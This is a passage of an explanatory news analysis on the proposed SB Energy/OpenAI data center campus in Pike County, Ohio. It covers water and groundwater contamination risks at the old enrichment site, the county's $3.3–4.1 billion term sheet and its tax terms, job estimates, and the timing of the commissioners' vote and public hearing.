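OpenAI expects that, once the cooling system is full, the data center will use about as much water as an office building with the same number of people. At a typical 15 gallons per worker a day, 2,500 employees would use less than 40,000 gallons a day. Even with water for cleaning equipment and watering the grounds, the total would be a small fraction of the nearly 2 million gallons a day that the Portsmouth site uses now.

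The developers are working with the Energy Department to use the department's existing water system at the site. OpenAI promised to pay for new water infrastructure that would benefit local communities. It did not say in its August announcement how much water the first filling would take. It plans to publish the expected water use when the site design is final and report actual use every year.

The cooling system will also produce some wastewater, because operators add chemicals to prevent corrosion and occasionally have to replace the liquid. Ohio EPA had considered a single statewide permit for data centers that discharge wastewater into lakes and rivers, but dropped the idea on 21 July (Donaldson, 2026, *Ohio EPA drops plan to permit data center discharges into lakes, rivers*). The agency cited public opposition and decided to consider each project individually (The Vindicator, 2026, *Ohio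 EPA rejects blanket wastewater permit for all data centers*). SB Energy would therefore need its own permit to discharge into a stream.

### Groundwater and the government's monitoring wells

Even low water use could put the groundwater at risk. In its comments of 20 November, Ohio EPA warned SB Energy about the solvent plumes beneath the old enrichment plant, just west of the project area: "Any pumping of groundwater near the facility could pull the plumes off-site." Salley found the warning in the company's permit file (*‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*, 2026).

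Pumping lowers the water level around a well, so nearby groundwater flows toward it and can carry contamination. Even if the data center gets its water from the Energy Department's system, builders may need to pump groundwater to keep foundation pits dry. The risk depends on where and how long they pump, and on whether the department's underground walls and treatment wells can keep the contaminated groundwater in place.

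Monitoring wells would help detect any movement, but six of the department's wells and some of its air monitors are now on land the developer has bought. On 24 November the department wrote to an affiliate of SB Energy that it needed the company's permission to keep the equipment there, and would otherwise remove it or abandon it in the ground.

SB Energy has good reason to agree, since the wells could show whether its construction was moving the contamination. Ohio EPA could probably also require continued access to the wells as a condition of its water-quality certification.

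## The agreement Pike County is negotiating

State and federal permits would allow SB Energy to build in Pike County, but a separate agreement will determine what local governments get in return. The company and the county commissioners have been negotiating it since July 2026. On 18 November the commissioners approved a five-page term sheet that would be worth $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 data centers. About half of that money depends on a tax arrangement that the two sides have not settled.

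### A small county

Pike County has 26,759 residents and an economy that produces about $1 billion a year, according to *SE Ohio Counties*, a profile by OhioSE, the region's economic development organization. The median household income is a little over $55,000, well below Ohio's median, and unemployment has long been among the highest in the state. The main industries are logistics, wood products, and paper products.

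Under the term sheet, the campus would bring in $192 million to $242 million a year at full size, or roughly $7,000 to $9,000 per county resident.

### Payments in lieu of taxes

The best-defined item in Pike County's term sheet is a $1.5 billion payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), which SB Energy would pay in exchange for a property tax exemption. Most of it would come in yearly payments of $5,411,764.71 for each building in operation:

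$5,411,764.71 × 17 buildings × 15 years ≈ $1.38 billion

SB Energy would owe the other $120 million even if no building was operating. It would pay $10 million within five business days of signing the final agreement, $40 million in September 2027, $50 million in September 2028 and $20 million in September 2029.

The early money is effectively an advance on later payments. Dividing $1.5 billion equally among 17 buildings over 15 years gives $5,882,353 a year for each building. The actual annual payment per building is $470,588 lower, and those reductions total $120 million over the life of a full campus. If SB Energy builds fewer than 17 buildings, it does not recover the whole advance, and local governments keep the difference.

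Seven local bodies would share the PILOT according to current property tax rates. They are the county, Scioto and Union townships, the Scioto Valley and Eastern school districts, the county's career and technology center, and a regional board for mental health and addiction services.

The yearly payment is a fixed dollar amount, so inflation would reduce its value. At 2.5 percent inflation, the fifteenth payment would buy nearly 30 percent less than the first.

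### Money for the rest of the county

Local governments that get no PILOT money would benefit from a separate $300 million. SB Energy would pay $100 million each time it closed the construction financing for the first, third and fifth buildings. Each $100 million would go to:

- the county's general fund ($49 million);
- the Pike 2040 Foundation, a new community fund ($20 million);
- the Waverly and Western school districts and the villages of Waverly, Piketon and Beaver ($5 million each);
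- the 12 remaining townships ($500,000 each).

The largest item is a guarantee of $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion in local sales tax. Data centers buy a lot of equipment, and the state may exempt this campus's purchases from sales tax, including the county's share. Even with an exemption, the guarantee would secure $5.9 million to $8.8 million a year for each operating building for 15 years. At least a fifth of any cash SB Energy paid under the guarantee would go to Pike 2040.

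SB Energy would also put up to $6 million into a coordination fund to reimburse local governments for documented costs caused by the project.

### If SB Energy builds only two or six buildings

Two buildings would be roughly enough for the first 800 MW. Six are planned near Bobo Road, according to the state records that Salley examined in October.

| Payment, in millions of dollars | No buildings | Two | Six | All 17 |
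|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early PILOT payments | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Yearly PILOT payments, 15 years | 0 | 162 | 487 | 1,380 |
| Payments tied to construction financing | 0 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Sales tax guarantee, 15 years | 0 | 176–265 | 529–794 | 1,500–2,250 |
| Coordination fund, at most | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 126 | 565–653 | 1,442–1,707 | 3,306–4,056 |

These totals assume that the final agreement keeps the same terms and that every building operates for 15 years. A two-building campus would bring in about a sixth of the advertised amount but more per building, about $282 million to $327 million, compared with $194 million to $239 million at full size. The early payments and the $300 million protect the county fairly well against a project that stops halfway.

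They do not protect the county if SB Energy runs out of money. NVIDIA's guarantee covers SB Energy's losses if OpenAI defaults, but not SB Energy's debts to local governments. The county would be safer with a guarantee from SoftBank or a bank, at least for the $110 million in early payments due after the first one.

### What the property tax exemption is worth

In return for the PILOT, SB Energy would pay no property tax on each building for 15 years. There seems to be no public estimate of what this would cost local governments, although such estimates exist elsewhere. Bailey (2026), in *Meta Data Center Receiving Approximately $50 Million a Year in Tax Breaks*, concluded that a Meta data center in Mason County, Kentucky, would contribute much less to schools and local government than it would otherwise owe.

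A rough calculation suggests that the same is true in Pike County. If the yearly tax were 1.5 percent of a building's market value, SB Energy's $5.4 million payment would equal the tax on a building worth about $360 million. Based on the company's average costs, each of the 17 buildings would cost about $9.2 billion before OpenAI installed any servers.

Not all of that would be taxable, because Ohio does not tax most business equipment as property. Much of a data center's cost is cooling and electrical equipment, some of which might not count as part of the building. But the exemption would be worth more than the PILOT if at least 4 percent of the cost was taxable. At 20 percent, the tax would be about $28 million a year per building, or five times the PILOT.

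The usual argument for such exemptions, that the company would otherwise build elsewhere and the county would get nothing, is weaker here because moving the project would mean redoing much of the work. SB Energy already has a federal lease and a tenant for the Ohio campus, and AEP has designed its new lines to meet at Piketon.

Other considerations favor the deal. Ohio generally gives school districts less aid as their taxable property grows, so the schools would probably lose some state money if they taxed the buildings in full. The exemption also ends after 15 years, while OpenAI's leases last 20, so local governments could tax each building for the last five years of its lease, although it would be worth less by then.

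The county may also be giving up little on federal land. Radio station 94.3 WKKJ reported that the project map shows one smaller building inside the old plant's Perimeter Road and one other data center complex on the federal property. SB Energy would pay the same amount for a building on federal land as for one on private land.

### The sales tax exemptions

SB Energy also wants to buy construction materials free of sales tax. Companies in Ohio often do this through a port authority, a local public body that can own a building during construction and lease it to the developer. The $300 million depends on a new Pike County port authority approving a full exemption.

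If the county's share of the sales tax is 1.5 percent, a $300 million payment equals the tax it would collect on $20 billion of materials. The first five buildings would cost about $46 billion, including labor and other untaxed expenses, so the payment probably makes up for the county's loss on those buildings, but it might not cover the loss on all 17. The state would lose considerably more because its sales tax rate is 5.75 percent.

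The guarantee on equipment looks less generous. NVIDIA's estimate for the first half of the campus implies that one full set of computing equipment would cost $280 billion to $380 billion. At 1.5 percent, the county's tax on it would be $4.2 billion to $5.7 billion, not counting replacements, but the guarantee is for at most $2.25 billion over 15 years.

However, the county may be unable to collect the full tax. If the state exempted the equipment, the county could get nothing without the guarantee. The guarantee's value therefore depends mainly on what SB Energy and the state agree to.

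### Taxes on the gas plant

The exemptions would not apply to the power plants or to AEP's transmission lines, and taxes on these could matter more to local budgets than anything in the table above. Even a yearly tax of 1 percent of the full gas plant's $33 billion cost would bring in $330 million, more than three times the yearly PILOT at full build-out.

But SoftBank has said that the US government would own the plant, and local governments generally cannot tax federal property. The commissioners therefore have a large stake in an ownership decision they do not control.

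### What the two sides have not agreed

The term sheet binds neither side. It summarizes terms "proposed by Pike County officials", and several of the most valuable ones are still open:

- **The sales tax guarantee:** its conditions depend on SB Energy's talks with the state.
- **Yearly payments to Pike 2040:** these could last up to 15 years, but SB Energy has not agreed to them, and the county lists the amount as "TBD".
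- **The construction tax exemption:** the port authority that would approve it still has to come into being.
- **The shares of local governments outside the PILOT:** the county and the others still have to divide most of the sales tax money in an agreement among themselves.

The negotiations may also grow to cover more land. According to WKKJ, the project map left out parcels north of the federal site, which were apparently not part of the talks.

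SB Energy's other commitments concern employment, quality of life, the environment, power use and infrastructure, including roads, water and sewer lines, and emergency response. These may matter more to the campus's neighbors than the money, but they will need precise wording. A noise limit, for example, is hard to enforce unless the final agreement sets a level in decibels, a place to measure it and a penalty for exceeding it. The agreement also has to specify who pays for road damage from construction traffic, and when.

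The $6 million coordination fund comes to only $200 to $240 for each of the 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers the county's lawyer expects. If SB Energy did not pay separately for roads and emergency services, the county would have to use its other income from the project to cover them.

### The community funds

Pike 2040 would receive $60 million from the payments tied to construction financing. If SB Energy paid the whole sales tax guarantee in cash, the foundation would get at least another $300 million to $450 million over the life of a full campus. If only two buildings were built, it would get about $55 million to $73 million in all. These figures exclude the yearly payments that SB Energy has not agreed to.

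The term sheet's total does not separately list the $40 million community benefits agreement that SB Energy promised in March or the project's $80 million community fund. That money could be in addition to the package, or the negotiators could count it as part of Pike 2040's share. The final agreement should specify which, because otherwise the same money could be counted toward two promises.

### From 10,000 construction jobs to 35,000

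In March the Energy Department formally estimated that the project would create more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years. An official suggested a figure of 35,000 the same day, and that has since become the usual one. SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, gave it in August, when he called the campus the world's largest construction project, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association. On 24 November the county's lawyer put the number at 25,000 to 30,000 workers.

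The larger number, 35,000 jobs, is SoftBank's estimate for the whole project, including the power plants and transmission lines. OpenAI also expects construction to take six years instead of four. It is unclear whether 35,000 people would be on site at once. If 6,000 people worked there at any time and a new group replaced them every year, a company could count 36,000 jobs over six years.

The county's lawyer seemed to mean workers present at the same time, since he described them as "in this community". That many would roughly double the county's population. Only 87,325 workers live within a 45-minute drive, according to OhioSE, and most already have jobs or lack construction training. Many builders would have to come from farther away and would need housing, which could raise rents for local people.

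Local agencies have started preparing. PORTSfuture's *PORTS Recruitment and Career Center Ribbon Cutting* (2026) describes a center that opened on 20 May to connect job seekers with companies at and around the old enrichment plant. The regional workforce board runs it and provides most of its funding.

### The 2,500 permanent jobs

SB Energy estimates that the finished campus would have about 2,500 permanent full-time jobs with an average salary of around $110,000, twice the county's median household income. The payroll would be about $275 million a year, more than a quarter of what the county's economy now produces. How much of that money stayed in the county would depend on where the employees lived.

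The estimate is plausible because it works out to about 147 jobs per building, and SB Energy's earlier figure of 300 to 400 for the first phase implies a similar number. At that rate, a two-building campus would employ around 300 people and a six-building campus around 900.

Still, 2,500 jobs are few for a project of this cost. The data centers would cost about $63 million per permanent job, even without the chips, so the county's long-term benefit depends much more on the tax terms than on employment. The payments in the term sheet depend on the number of buildings, and SB Energy would owe no more if it hired fewer people than it expects.

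### A vote before the public could comment

Negotiators finished the term sheet at 1:30 in the morning, and the commissioners approved it a few hours later. The commissioner leading the meeting said the board had gone through parts of the text before but was seeing the whole document for the first time. He presented this as openness, because the public was getting the document as soon as the board did.

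The county's lawyer, John Oberle of Ice Miller, stressed that the vote changed little. "There won't be any money until we sign the definitive agreement," he said, according to Salley. Someone at the commissioners' table called the deal the largest community benefit package in the country. That description is misleading even if the total is a record, because much of the money would replace taxes that SB Energy would otherwise owe.

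Residents were able to comment six days later. Salley (2026), in *Pike County takes public comment Nov. 24*, focused mainly on the order of the two events. He also noted that speakers at the first meeting had valued the package as high as $3.6 billion to $4 billion, while the county's press release gave $3.3 billion. Both fall within the term sheet's range, but the lower figure is safer to quote.

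Approving the terms before the hearing weakened the county's position, even though the board signed nothing binding, asked for comments and still has to vote on a final agreement in public. SB Energy can now treat the terms as a starting point that the board has accepted, and residents who want a larger PILOT or a shorter exemption have to ask the commissioners to reopen them. Holding the hearing first would have delayed the vote by about a week.

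### The hearing of 24 November

The commissioners held the hearing at the county government center in Waverly, where some people had to stand. Oberle opened by saying, "Nothing has been decided." *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026) reported that the lawyer was open about the project's scale and admitted that it would bring "some disruption".

Oberle also defended the county against the charge of secrecy. He said that more than 28,000 postcards had gone to "every home in the community" and that there had been 25 open houses. The postcards outnumber the county's residents, so there must have been several mailings or a wider mailing area. None of this outreach could have included the finished term sheet, which did not exist until 18 November.

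Each resident had three minutes to speak. They talked about water, noise, contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, and letters from companies that wanted to buy their property. Salley worked from a recording by Vina Colley, who has campaigned over the enrichment plant's contamination for more than 40 years. The recording runs for over three and a half hours, but WKKJ reported that the session ended at about 8:15 p.m., less than two hours after it began. People may have kept talking after the commissioners finished.

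Many of these concerns are not about money, the term sheet's main subject. A larger PILOT would not help someone who fears contaminated dust from the construction site or does not want to leave a family home. The commissioners could address some of these concerns by asking for independent monitoring of air and wells, limits on noise and a fair process for buying homes near the campus.

### The supporters' case

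Supporters say the region has waited decades for a new employer of this size. In statements published by SB Energy after the August announcement, US Senator Bernie Moreno welcomed a project at Piketon "after 40 years of promises", and State Senator Shane Wilkin called it the most significant economic development in southern Ohio's modern history. The county's website describes a possible "once-in-a-generation opportunity".

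They make a strong case that the benefits are large. Even the two-building version would bring local governments more than $500 million if SB Energy agreed to the sales tax guarantee, and no other employer has offered Pike County anything close to this. But that doesn't mean these are the best terms the county could get.

It is hard to tell which side most residents are on. About 100 people came to the hearing, less than half a percent of the population, and opponents of a project are usually more likely to attend than people who are content with it. The politicians' statements are no better a measure of local opinion, because the developer chose which ones to publish.

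The commissioners still have some bargaining power. SB Energy can start grading land without the agreement, but it has good reason to sign before it spends heavily on construction, because without the exemptions it would owe sales tax on its materials and property tax on its buildings. The commissioners have to consider the final agreement at a separate public meeting and had not voted on one by early December.
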